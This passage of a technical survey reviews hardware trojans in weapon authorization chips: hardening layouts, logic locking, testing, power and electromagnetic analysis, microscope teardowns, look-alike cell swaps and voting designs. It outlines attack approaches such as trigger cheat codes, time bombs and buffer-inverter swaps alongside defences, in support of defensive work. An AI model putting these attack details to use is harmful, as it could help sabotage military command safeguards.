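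The contest is stronger evidence than most tests of a defence because different people designed the defences and attacked them. A real foundry could also remove dummy cells, which the contest did not allow. But the result does not mean that every trojan fitted into every layout, and a hardened layout may still force an attacker to use a smaller or less reliable trojan.

Trippel and colleagues protect the important wires instead of filling the empty space. They surround each one with guard wires, so that a foundry cannot connect a trojan to it without cutting or moving a guard. After manufacture, the customer sends an electrical pulse down the guard wires and looks for changes in the reflection. They report that this defeats A2 with an overhead of about 1 percent. Matthew Hicks helped design both A2 and this defence. The evidence comes from a program that assesses layouts, not from a contest.

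Guard wires would suit a signature checker because few of its wires carry the decision. The designer could guard the result, the size check and the output of the key store, and leave most of the arithmetic unguarded, since tampering there would mainly cause false refusals. But Trippel and colleagues address only trojans that add parts. Guard wires would not stop a foundry from changing dopants or replacing a buffer with an altered one of the same size.

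### Hiding the design from the foundry

Logic locking adds gates that work properly only when the chip holds a secret string of bits. The owner loads this string after manufacture, so the foundry never sees it and cannot fully work out what the circuit does. This makes it harder for an attacker to find the right wire. Earlier locking schemes have proved weak, because machine-learning programs have predicted from the list of gates alone how the secret bits control a circuit. Perez and Pagliarini considered the security guarantees of locking insufficient.

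*TroLLoc*, by Wang and colleagues, combines locking with layout hardening. They tested the combination on layouts from the 2022 and 2023 contests held by the International Symposium on Physical Design, a chip-layout conference. They report that it resisted both trojan insertion, as in the 2023 contest, and four published attacks on locking. The defence has held so far, but its designers ran the tests. Johann Knechtel is an author of both *TroLLoc* and the 2025 account of the contest. The difference between the two results may come from the locking or from who carried out the attacks.

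The tests also assume that the attacker has no unlocked chip to study, which is true for the first production run. Weapons may stay in production for many years, and by the second run an enemy could have taken a working chip from a captured weapon and passed what it learned to an accomplice at the foundry. Locking also adds a secret that the authorization chip must protect.

In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted one adds the upper layers, so the untrusted foundry does not see how all the parts connect. Yang and colleagues doubt that this would stop A2. They argue that an attacker might still identify the right wires, perhaps with help from someone on the design team, and that A2's trigger circuit uses only the lowest layer of metal, which the untrusted foundry makes. They did not test this argument on a split chip.

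Perez and Pagliarini reject split manufacturing because it is impractical for large-scale production. That objection is weaker for authorization chips, because a military buys far fewer of them than a phone company buys processors and may accept a higher price for each.

### What the builders knew beforehand

All these researchers chose their own targets and had access to the designs. An outsider trying to sabotage an authorization chip would have to find out much more.

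| Demonstration | What the builders had | What a saboteur would still need to find |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | The processor's source text and the software running on it | The part of the weapon's software that checks signatures |
| Perez and Pagliarini | Layouts they had made themselves | The wire that carries the decision |
| Yang and colleagues | An open-source processor that ran any program they wrote | A wire that switches rapidly only for unusual messages |
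| Dharavath and colleagues | The full list of gates in each circuit | The buffer on the result wire, and a rare signal to trigger it |
| Becker and colleagues | Detailed public information on the generator and its self-test | A check that can fail permanently without the buyer noticing |

Perez and Pagliarini gave their hypothetical employee only the finished layout, but they had designed that layout themselves and knew where everything was. The 2025 contest was more realistic in this respect because the attackers worked on layouts that other people had hardened, though they still knew what kind of circuit they were attacking.

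An attacker could easily get some of this knowledge about a signature checker. ML-DSA is a public standard, so the attacker knows which calculations the chip must perform and in roughly what order. If the weapon maker buys a ready-made verifier, the attacker can buy the same one and study it for months before the layout reaches the foundry. A secret in-house design would slow the attacker down, unless someone who worked on it leaked the details.

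None of these researchers gave an attacker the layout of an unfamiliar signature checker and measured how long the attacker took to find the wire that signals a valid signature. That test would show more about the danger to authorization chips than building an even smaller trojan in another open-source processor would.

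## How well inspection and testing find hardware trojans

A buyer who suspects that a foundry has altered an authorization chip can send the chip false orders, measure the power it draws, or take it apart and photograph the circuit. Each method can catch some alterations that the others miss. Photographs can show the extra circuitry needed for a trigger long enough to defeat testing. A change too small to show in the photographs may leave no room for a trigger, in which case a well-chosen test can find it.

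### Testing with false orders

In a functional test, the buyer sends the chip inputs and checks the outputs. The results are easy to judge for an authorization chip, because every invalid order should produce a no. The difficulty is the number of invalid orders. A cheat code 64 bits long has $2^{64}$ possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take

$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 585\ \text{years}.$$

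A buyer who tested for a year would have about one chance in 585 of finding the code, and that assumes much faster checks than signature checkers can do. El-Hadedy and Hwu's design takes 0.7 milliseconds per check, so the full search would take about 400 million years.

Testing many chips at once does not solve the problem. A million chips, each running a billion tests a second, could try every 64-bit value in about five hours, but a 128-bit code would take them $2^{64}$ times as long. A code of that length fits easily in an ML-DSA signature, which is more than 2,000 bytes long. The attacker may also split the code across several orders, in which case sending every possible order once would not find it.

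Time bombs that count orders are much easier to find. To be useful, they have to go off during the weapon's service life. A weapon that checks 100 orders a day for 20 years makes 730,000 checks, which a tester can run in under nine minutes. A time bomb that measures elapsed time is harder to find, because the tester has to wait or find a way to speed up the chip's clock.

A tester can try to make the chip's rarely used wires switch instead of trying every value, since a trigger probably depends on some of those wires. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) used a language model to do this for processors whose design the buyer cannot see. They ran ordinary programs on a simulated open-source processor and noted which signals seldom changed. The language model then wrote short programs to activate those signals. When a program failed, the system returned the error to the model for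 another attempt. The researchers then ran the programs on simulations of two other processors of similar design and activated 79 to 100 percent of the rare signals, depending on the part of the processor.

"Rare" here includes signals that take their less common value, or change at all, up to 5 percent of the time, whereas a 64-bit cheat code would come up by chance once in $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ inputs. Hasan and colleagues also left out signals that never changed during the ordinary programs, which are the ones an attacker would most like to use. They did reach some much rarer combinations of events. For a signature checker, the equivalent would be a set of almost valid orders that together trigger every reason for refusal. Such a set would test the checker's intended logic well, but it could still miss an arbitrary cheat code.

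### Comparing power and radio emissions

A trojan can affect a chip's power consumption and radio emissions before anyone triggers it, because its transistors leak a little current and some of them may switch. The usual way to detect this is to run the same task on the suspect chip and on a golden reference, and compare the measurements. However, good chips also differ from one another. If they differ in power with a standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and a single measurement has noise $\sigma_m$, the average of $n$ measurements of one chip has a spread of

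$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{n}}.$$

Repeating the measurement reduces the noise but not the differences between chips. King and colleagues' smaller trojan added 0.05 percent to a processor's gate count. If trojan-free chips differ by even 1 percent in total power, nobody could detect such a trojan from that total. Researchers therefore look for patterns in time or frequency that a trojan would produce and ordinary variation would not.

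A golden reference is also hard to get. If the foundry changed the mask, every chip in the production run has the trojan, so another chip from that run can't serve as the reference. A buyer could measure a few chips, take them apart to confirm they match the design, and keep the measurements as the reference. But Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, point out that designs can change between production lots, which would make the old measurements useless.

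Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026), in *PATCH-FFT*, tried to detect trojans that are still dormant. Their method converts a power trace into a spectrum, which shows the signal's strength at each frequency, and a neural network classifies the spectrum as clean or infected. They used published traces from an AES encryption circuit on an FPGA, with eight trojans that leak the key. The network correctly classified 89.6 percent of traces in the test with dormant trojans and 92.3 percent in the test with active ones.

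The network did best on trojans with a counter or number generator that runs constantly, reaching 95.5 percent or more while they were dormant. It did worst, at 77.3 percent, on a trojan that leaks the key through tiny changes in leakage current. If this pattern holds, a time bomb that counts clock cycles should be easier to find than a cheat code that waits for its input.

These figures probably overstate what a buyer could achieve. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each trojan on traces of that trojan, which a buyer would not have. All the traces for each trojan came from a single FPGA. When the researchers added artificial noise to imitate differences between chips, accuracy for dormant trojans fell to 80.4 percent at the highest noise level. It is also unclear what the clean traces contain, because the paper labels them "TrojanDisabled" and elsewhere uses almost the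 same name for traces with a dormant trojan.

### Attempts to do without a reference

In January 2026, Tahghigh and Salmani described a method meant to detect continuously running trojans from a chip's radio emissions, without a reference for comparison. They recorded 500 traces of an AES circuit and used a statistical program to sort the signal into groups over time windows of different lengths. In the clean circuit, the number of groups changed with the window length. With the trojan running, it stayed at about three over much of the range, as if one steady signal dominated the rest.

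*Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels* (Tahghigh and Salmani, March 2026) tested two trojans, one based on the same published example as the January trojan. The leaking trojan raised the number of groups close to the program's limit of ten, whereas in January the number fell to three. In both papers, the number varied less with the trojan than without it. The limit may explain some of that steadiness in the March test, since a count stuck at its maximum cannot vary much, but the researchers found the same pattern with limits of eight and twelve.

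Both papers compare the infected circuit with the clean one. The method therefore still needs a clean circuit to show how much variation is normal, and a buyer with a single unknown chip would not have one.

In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) tested a way to detect trojans that are activated by a trigger. They put four trojans into an AES circuit on an FPGA and recorded its electromagnetic emissions over 1,000 encryptions, during which they deliberately triggered each trojan. A program then looked for a second, distinct group of traces. It found one for all four trojans and none for the clean circuit.

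Their rule classifies a chip as suspicious only if the abnormal group makes up at least 20 percent of the traces. The first trojan easily exceeded that threshold because it was on for about half of the test. The third barely exceeded it, at 21 percent. According to the published schedule, the third trojan was on for about 106 of the 1,000 encryptions, so the program may have counted many normal traces as abnormal. If it had counted correctly, the abnormal group would have been about 10.6 percent of the traces, and the rule would have cleared the chip.

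An attacker needs to use a cheat code on an authorization chip only once. A single abnormal trace among 1,000 would fall far below the limit, and by then the weapon might already have fired. This method is therefore useful only if the buyer can trigger the trojan many times during testing, but a buyer who could do that would already have seen the chip accept a false order.

### The Bochum trial

Photographs of a chip can reveal a trojan without anyone triggering it. In the largest public test of this method, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany compared photographs of four chips with their design files. The university's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes the test, which Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues presented in May 2023.

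Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured in 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so Moos made 40 small changes to the design files instead. His colleagues then searched for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what he had changed or where.

The researchers ground and etched the chips until an electron microscope could photograph the lowest layers, which contain the standard cells. The picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 images and shows about 571,000 cells. A program laid the design file over the picture and checked whether each cell was the type named in the file. Dirt was a serious problem because a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

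The team found all the changes on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips and missed three on the 28-nanometre chip, for a total of 37 out of 40. The university gives 500 false alarms for the three larger chips, among more than 1.5 million cells examined. But Dorschel and colleagues, who reanalysed the images in 2026, list only 153 for those chips: 136 at 90 nanometres, 6 at 65 and 11 at 40. Another 343 came from the 28-nanometre chip, which brings the total to 496, so the university's 500 almost certainly covers all four chips. The 1.5 million cells may also cover all four, in which case the program wrongly flagged about one cell in 3,000.

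Altering the files was a fair substitute for altering the chips, because the program only looks for mismatches between the two. The changes were less realistic. According to Dorschel and colleagues, Puschner's team picked replacement cells at random, whereas an attacker who expected an inspection would pick cells that look like the originals. The changes also did not have to do anything useful, such as make a chip accept a forged order.

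This method needs a trustworthy design file. Thummala and colleagues warn that interpreting the images becomes subjective without one. A weapon maker that designs its own ASIC has such a file, but a buyer of COTS parts usually does not. Images of an FPGA would not show the signature checker.

### Cells with opposite functions that look the same

The university hoped a cleaner laboratory and a better microscope would reveal the changes the team had missed. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to test whether poor image quality had caused the misses. Three of them, including Moos, had worked on the original trial.

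They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, the small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring above. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. To compare two types, they divided the number of vias that match by the total number in both. If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75. They treated a cell as suspicious if another type fit it clearly better than the type named in the design file.

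The table compares the old and new methods on the 24 of the 40 changes in which Moos had replaced one working cell with another. Each chip had six of these replacements.

| Chip | Missed in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0 | 343 | 91 |

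The new method found the three missed changes in the same pictures, so the earlier misses came from the old method of comparison, not the microscope. Dorschel and colleagues write that they reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two. The 5,000 false alarms at 65 nanometres came from bright spots that the program misidentified as vias. An inspector who spent ten seconds on each could check them all in about 14 hours, which is tolerable for a weapon.

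A clean score on 24 random changes, however, is weak evidence that the method would catch a careful attacker. When Dorschel and colleagues compared every type of cell with every other type of the same width, they found pairs with different functions and identical vias. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, four of which consisted of a buffer and an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one pair each. The 65-nanometre library had none, but its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the look-alikes in the four libraries are logical opposites, and the researchers call them "invisible inversions".

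A better microscope might not help much with these pairs, because the cells have the same shape. Dorschel and colleagues think that photographing the first metal layer would not separate the closest pairs. Dopant-sensitive images might, but the researchers expect imaging a whole chip this way to be expensive and difficult. They also found that cells resemble each other more in the 28-nanometre library, with an average score of 0.5, than in the others, which averaged 0.35 to 0.37. One library is not enough to prove a trend, but the result suggests using an older process for an authorization chip, which does not need the fastest transistors.

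### A backdoor made of look-alike cells

To show what an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues put a backdoor into Ibex, an open-source processor. They prepared complete layouts for two manufacturing processes, then replaced three cells in the 65-nanometre layout and two in the 28-nanometre layout. After the change, the circuit that checks whether a program may use protected functions always allowed access. The new cells fitted the existing wires, so nothing else had to change. The researchers tested the layouts in simulation and did not have them manufactured.

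A similar swap in an authorization chip could change every rejection to an approval, and photographs like those from Bochum would not show it. But this backdoor has no trigger, so a single forged order would expose it. A foundry could also alter dopants to disable only the size limit on the response, which would be harder to notice.

Dorschel and colleagues expect that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps. Each swap gives the inspector another chance to find the trojan, unless the attacker can build the whole trigger from look-alikes, which nobody has shown to be possible in a signature checker. So a trojan is much harder to hide from a buyer who both photographs the chip and tests every rule of the signature check than from a buyer who does only one.

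The researchers propose leaving the look-alike cells out of the design. Designers can set their software to avoid certain cells and build the same functions from others. At 28 nanometres, excluding nine types of cell, each in eight variants, increased the chip's area by 0.013 percent and its power consumption by 0.022 percent, and worsened its timing by 0.047 percent. The foundry could still insert the excluded cells, but they would replace cells that look different, so the comparison would flag them.

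Analysing a library takes about a day on a laptop for 28 nanometres and a few hours for the older processes, plus two to four hours of checking by hand. Designers can reuse the result for every chip made with that library, so the designer of an authorization chip has no good reason to skip this step. The analysis has to be done before manufacture, so it does not help with chips already in stock. It also does not protect against a foundry that changes dopants or the inside of a cell.

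### What opening some chips says about the others

Preparing a chip for an electron microscope destroys it. X-rays can produce detailed images without damaging the chip, but for now this requires a particle accelerator, and infrared images are too coarse. The buyer therefore has to judge the chips installed in a weapon by opening others from the same batch.

The reliability of that judgement depends on where the attacker made the change. A change in the mask is in every chip, so one thorough teardown can reveal it. If someone swapped chips after manufacture, only some of them are bad. If 1 percent of a large delivery is bad, an inspector who opens 100 chips at random has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one bad chip, and opening 300 raises the chance to 95 percent, by the same calculation as for counterfeits. The table gives the chances for a delivery of 10,000, assuming a teardown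 never misses an altered chip.

| Altered chips in the delivery | Open 1 | Open 100 | Open 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, through the mask | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 64% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 3% |

Weapon makers often order far fewer than 10,000 chips, which makes the problem worse. If five chips in an order of 500 are bad, the inspector has to destroy 225 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. If the order contains a single planted chip, the chance of finding it equals the share of the order that the inspector destroys.

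Opening more chips cannot make up for a weakness in the inspection. If the foundry changed the mask using look-alike cells, the inspector will miss the change in every chip. The money would be better spent examining one chip in a different way, for example with dopant-sensitive images. A foundry that expects a teardown could also use a second set of masks for a few wafers, the silicon discs on which it prints the chips. The buyer should therefore open at least one chip from every wafer, if the foundry will say which wafer each chip came from.

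Power measurements can extend the result of a teardown to unopened chips. The buyer measures every chip, opens a few, and then looks for unopened chips whose measurements differ from those of the opened ones. This should reveal a crude substitute from another factory, but it may miss a chip that differs by a few dozen gates.

### Automated searches of the design

A photograph can show only that a chip matches its design file. If a rogue employee or a supplier put the trojan into the design, the chip will still match. Most of the automated detectors published in 2025 and 2026 search the design itself, as text or as a list of gates.

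Some detection methods do very well on trojans of a known kind. A 2025 contest organised by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, asked teams to find ten types of trojan in lists of gates. The organisers supplied labelled examples and encouraged machine learning, but Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, wrote simple rules by hand. One rule looks for a row of memory cells that stores the last input, a circuit that compares it with fixed values, and a single output that can force a reset. On designs that contained trojans, the rules scored an average of 2.957 out of 3, better than the top five teams and a language model the researchers trained for comparison. The rules processed all 60 test designs in under a minute.

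The researchers wrote the rules after studying examples of the same ten types, so the score does not measure how well the rules would find other types. Several rules also rely on wire names, which a list of gates recovered from a finished chip does not include.

In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) trained three detectors on public examples, which have at most tens of thousands of gates, and tested them on unfamiliar trojans in designs with up to 9.7 million connections. One detector could not process the four largest designs. In the smallest design, it detected rarely used wires but did not find the trigger, and in the next smallest it did no better than chance on the rarest wires. The best detector was 49 to 70 percent accurate.

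Members of the same team had built the two detectors that could handle every design, so they had no obvious reason to understate those detectors' performance. But they deliberately made the test hard, using a language model to suggest triggers and another program to choose hiding places where detection would be difficult. The payloads were harmless imitations. Detectors might do better on a chip that only checks signatures, which would be much smaller than the largest of these designs. The poor results apply more directly if the checker is one block in a large processor.

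*TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models trained on hardware code to locate suspicious lines in a design. Its training set contains more than 17,000 designs but only four families of trojan, so it may also have trouble detecting new ones.

Signature checkers pose a special problem for detectors that look for rare signals. Even a trojan-free checker compares many bits to produce a single accept bit, which random inputs will practically never set. A detector may therefore flag the accept wire as the trigger of a trojan activated by a secret input. Engineers would have to rule out this false alarm by hand, and the attacker would probably hide the real trojan nearby.

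In formal verification, engineers state a rule that the design must obey, and a program tries to prove that no input can break it. They don't have to guess what a trojan looks like. Researchers at North Dakota State University and Southern Illinois University Edwardsville used this approach on a type of circuit that works without a clock. They built trojans that respond only to abnormal inputs, and their method found all of them in 28 designs (NDSU, 2026). The same team made the trojans and the method, so it knew which abnormal inputs to look for.

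According to Popryho and colleagues, the usual drawbacks of formal verification are that proofs for large circuits take a great deal of computing and that somebody has to write complete and precise rules. A signature checker suits the method better than most circuits, because the ML-DSA standard defines exactly which signatures are valid. Proving the whole calculation correct might still take too much computing. Engineers could start with a narrower rule, that the accept wire turns on only when the hash comparison, the size check and the sequence check have all passed. A cheat code that forces the accept wire on would break this rule, however long the code is. The proof would cover only the design, so the buyer would still have to open some of the finished chips and compare them with the design.

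## Designs that tolerate an untrusted chip

Inspection and testing can both miss a trojan, so some engineers try to build systems that stay safe even if they contain a bad chip. The usual method is to give the same job to several chips and act only if enough of them give the same answer. Airliners already do this to guard against ordinary faults. The Boeing 777's main flight computer, for example, runs each calculation on three processors and takes a majority vote. Sabotage is harder to guard against, because an attacker who has put trojans in several chips can make them all act at the same moment.

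### Myst and its groups of three

In 2017, Mavroudis and colleagues built Myst, a device that stores secret keys and signs documents with them. Its circuit board holds 120 commercial security chips of the kind used in smart cards. The chips work in 40 groups of three, with each chip in a group coming from a different manufacturer. An FPGA passes messages to and from the chips, and the design accounts for the possibility that the FPGA is malicious too.

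No chip ever holds a whole key. To create one, each chip in a group picks a secret random number $x_i$. The group's private key is the sum

$$x = x_1 + x_2 + x_3,$$

but no chip calculates it. Instead, each chip publishes $x_i G$, where $G$ is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and the multiplication is practically impossible to reverse. Adding the three results gives the public key $xG$. To sign a document, each chip produces part of the signature from its own number, and the parts add up to a complete signature. An attacker who controls two of the chips still lacks the third number and cannot sign anything.

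Anyone who wants a signature must send a signed request. Each chip stores the public keys of authorized users and checks the request independently. A chip with a trojan might accept a forged request and release its part of the signature, but a chip without one in the same group would reject the request, leaving the signature incomplete. Each chip therefore acts as an authorization chip, and no extra circuit has to count approvals.

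This protection adds little delay. Signing took about 517 milliseconds whether the group had one chip or ten. A preparatory step took another 169 milliseconds, but the chips can do it in advance. All 40 groups together produced 77 signatures a second.

For a group whose chips come from $k$ foundries, Mavroudis and colleagues give the formula

$$\Pr[\text{secure}] = 1 - \Pr[\text{error}]^k,$$

where $\Pr[\text{error}]$ is the probability that a given chip is bad. If that is 1 percent, a group of three is secure with a probability of 99.9999 percent. Each extra chip adds the same cost and divides the remaining risk by another 100.

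Multiplying the probabilities like this is correct only if the supply chains are independent. Mavroudis and colleagues assume an adversary who cannot compromise all of them. They acknowledge that there is no accepted way to calculate $\Pr[\text{error}]$, and that a company buying commercial chips often knows too little about how they were made to estimate it.

The design also depends on sound software, because all three chips run the same program and an error or backdoor in it would affect the whole group. The team chose JavaCard chips, which make it easy to mix manufacturers because they can run the same program whoever makes them. The program is not simple. The standard JavaCard functions lacked much of the necessary mathematics, so the team wrote its own elliptic-curve library and extended an unmaintained library for large numbers.

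Myst does not protect against a manufacturer that makes its chips stop working, because a group needs all three parts of the signature. The other 39 groups help when individual chips wear out, but a malicious manufacturer could stop them all, since each contains chips from the same three manufacturers. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this weakness because a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks secrets. That is reasonable for a server, but nobody can replace a chip in a missile in flight.

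Myst would suit the commander's signing equipment better than the weapon. Becker and colleagues' random number trojan would weaken only one of the three secret numbers, and an attacker could not guess the key as long as one chip generated its number properly. But a large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve mathematics that Myst uses. Equipment that signs orders with ML-DSA would need different protocols for splitting the key.

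### Three verifiers and a vote

A weapon that checks orders against a public key has no secret to split, so it can use a simpler design that repeats the same calculation on several commercial processors. Mavroudis and colleagues criticise earlier systems of this kind because every processor holds the secrets, but that objection does not apply to a signature checker. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) describes a similar arrangement, in which three versions of a circuit from different vendors vote on each result. Voting protects against wrong results but not against leaks, which is acceptable here because the checker holds no secrets.

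Suppose a weapon has three verifiers and an attacker has compromised each one independently with probability $p = 1$ percent. Suppose also that a compromised verifier can give either wrong answer. If the weapon acts only when all three accept an order, the attacker needs all three to cause a false acceptance but only one to cause a false refusal:

$$p^3 = 0.0001\%, \qquad 1-(1-p)^3 = 2.97\%.$$

If two of the three are enough, the attacker needs two compromised verifiers for either error, and the probability of each is

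$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.03\%.$$

Requiring all three chips to agree makes false acceptance 10,000 times less likely than with a single chip, but false refusal about three times more likely. Requiring only two to agree makes both errors about 34 times less likely. A military might require all three for a weapon that could start a war by firing at the wrong moment, and only two for an interceptor that has seconds to stop a missile.

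Ordinary wear strengthens the case for requiring only two of the three verifiers. If 5 percent of verifiers have failed after years in storage, a weapon that needs all three will be unable to accept orders in 14 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent for a weapon that needs two.

These percentages apply differently to a fleet depending on how the attacker got in. If someone swapped individual chips in a depot, 2.97 percent means the attacker can stop about 297 weapons in a fleet of 10,000. If someone changed a mask at a foundry, every weapon in the fleet has the same trojan, and 2.97 percent is the chance that the attacker can stop all 10,000 at once.

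### Chips that share a weakness

All these figures assume that the three verifiers have nothing in common. Suppose that, in addition to the independent risks, there is a probability $c$ of 0.1 percent that a single cause has compromised every verifier. With $k$ verifiers that must all agree, the probability of a false acceptance becomes

$$c + (1-c)\,p^k.$$

For three verifiers this is 0.1001 percent, about a thousand times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

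| Arrangement | False acceptance, independent | False refusal, independent | False acceptance, with shared cause | False refusal, with shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Two chips, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.11% | 2.09% |
| Three chips, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Three chips, all must agree | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 0.10% | 3.07% |

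With a shared cause this likely, the strict rule loses most of its advantage. Requiring all three chips to agree lowers false acceptance only from 0.13 to 0.10 percent, while raising false refusal from 0.13 to 3.07 percent. Adding chips would not help, because even ten verifiers that must all agree would have a 0.10 percent chance of false acceptance. The weapon maker should therefore first try to reduce $c$.

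The figure of 0.1 percent is only an example, and nobody has the data to estimate the real one. But three verifiers could easily share a weakness. They might contain the same purchased design block, or their designers might have used the same compromised software. Three brands of chip might come from one foundry. One workshop might load the attacker's public key into all three, or three honest teams might all forget to limit the size of the response. Thummala and colleagues note that it is difficult to prove that a particular chip is unmodified, and a weapon maker would have similar trouble proving that three chips had been designed, made and programmed separately.

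Buying from three foundries does not remove the risk from a shared design. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a paper for NIST by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), rates the threat from groups of conspirators on a scale from 0 to 10. A designer, an integrator and a manufacturer colluding to insert a trojan score 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer more dangerous because someone who knows the inside of a chip can choose a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout. The ratings are judgements and show only the order of the threats. If that order is right, having three foundries make the same design guards against a malicious manufacturer but not against the greater threat of a malicious designer. With a single design house, Myst likewise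 protects only against tampering during manufacture.

The NIST paper examines collusion between people who work on the same chip. A vote can also fail if people working on different chips collude, but the paper does not rate that risk. One foundry employee can make the cell swap that Dorschel and colleagues describe, so an attacker might need only three accomplices, one at each foundry, to make the vote fail.

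A weapon maker could reduce the shared risk by having separate teams write the verifiers from the published standard, using different design software and different chips. Separate people should load the keys. The weapon maker could also give each verifier a different key to check, so that an order needs three signatures from three signing devices. Then an attacker who stole one signing key could not authorize an action. However, orders would be longer. Three ML-DSA signatures total more than 6,000 bytes, which would take at least 20 seconds to send over a slow radio link of 2,400 bits a second.

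Voting can still work when every chip has a trojan, provided the attackers do not cooperate, as Mavroudis and colleagues point out about Myst. If rival states have each compromised one verifier, an order containing one state's cheat code will win only one vote.

### Using chips that all come from one untrusted factory

A country without its own chip industry may be unable to find three independent suppliers. Researchers have proposed several designs for this situation. In these designs, a small trusted circuit, usually called the master, supervises chips that may all contain trojans.

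| Design | Untrusted chips | What the master does | How long the protection lasts | Can a trojan stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing amplification | Several groups of three | Splits inputs, combines answers, takes a vote | A fixed number of uses | Very unlikely within that number |
| Comparison without cryptography | 12, or perhaps 2 | Compares answers | Unlimited, but some answers may be wrong | Yes |
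| Proof-checking | 1 | Checks a proof of every answer | Unlimited | Yes |

*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) introduced testing amplification, which keeps a trojan from distinguishing a test from real use. To block cheat codes, the master combines the input with random bits to produce three shares, each of which looks random on its own. It sends one share to each of three chips, so no chip receives the real input. The chips calculate with the shares, exchange intermediate results through the master and return three shares of the answer, which the master combines. Even an enemy who chooses the order that reaches the weapon cannot control what any single chip receives.

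To guard against time bombs, a tester runs each chip a random number of times, between 1 and $t$, and checks every answer. The weapon then uses the chip at most $n$ times. A time bomb succeeds only if it goes off during those $n$ uses. The attacker had to set the trigger count without knowing when the tester would stop, so the chance of success is at most $n/t$. With up to a million tests and 10,000 uses, the maximum chance is 1 percent.

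To lower the risk further, the designer uses $\lambda$ groups of three chips. The tester stops at a different random point for each group, and the master takes a majority vote. The probability that the system ever gives a wrong answer is then at most

$$\left(\frac{4n}{t}\right)^{\lceil \lambda/2 \rceil}.$$

In the same example, five groups reduce the risk to 0.0064 percent. Unlike Myst, this design does not need even one honest chip. It relies on the tester's random choices, rather than on independent suppliers, to make failures independent. Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of their first theorem in 2020, so anyone building such a system should use the exact bound in the revised paper.

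*Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype that encrypts data with AES. It has one group of three FPGAs, and a fourth that acts as the master, on a board costing $120. The prototype encrypted between 354 and 2,392 kilobits a second, depending on the number of wires between the chips. Even at the highest speed, each block of data took 2,140 clock cycles, compared with 11 for an ordinary AES circuit used elsewhere in the design. Most of the delay comes from messages between the chips.

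The master needs the equivalent of only 152 to 430 simple logic gates, depending on the number of groups, compared with 2,400 for a very compact AES circuit. An inspector would therefore have much less to examine, although Bronchain and colleagues leave open whether a useful trojan could still fit into a circuit that small.

They also calculated that, after a week of testing, a larger system with faster connections and 13 groups of FPGAs could encrypt a billion bits with a $2^{-89}$ chance of error. They put the cost at $640, but the 39 FPGAs alone would cost about $663 at the price the paper gives, so the estimate leaves out the circuit board and other parts.

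The buyer still has to trust the master and the tester. The chips must also have no way to communicate except through the master, so each FPGA on the prototype has its own power supply, and the team disconnects the programming link after use. The guarantee covers only digital trojans, which receive their triggers through the chip's normal inputs. A chip with a hidden antenna could receive a cheat code directly, so a weapon would need good shielding around every chip.

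Nobody has built a signature checker this way. If the design slowed El-Hadedy and Hwu's check as much as it slowed AES, the check would take about 0.14 seconds instead of 0.7 milliseconds, which many weapons could tolerate. For the earlier example of a weapon that makes 730,000 checks in 20 years, using 13 groups and setting $t$ at 29.2 million would keep the risk of a wrong answer to at most one in ten million, and testing would take up to 47 days. The 0.14 seconds and 47 days are rough estimates, because much of ML-DSA's arithmetic multiplies by fixed numbers from the public key, which requires no messages between the chips, but the hash function would require many.

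The limit on the number of uses is a bigger problem, because checking a forgery also counts as a use. An enemy who transmitted false orders continuously could use up all 730,000 checks in about 28 hours. The weapon would then have to stop accepting orders or continue without the guarantee. The designer could put an ordinary signature checker in front of the protected one to reject most forgeries. A trojan in this front checker could not by itself cause a false acceptance, but it could block genuine orders.

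### Comparing ordinary chips

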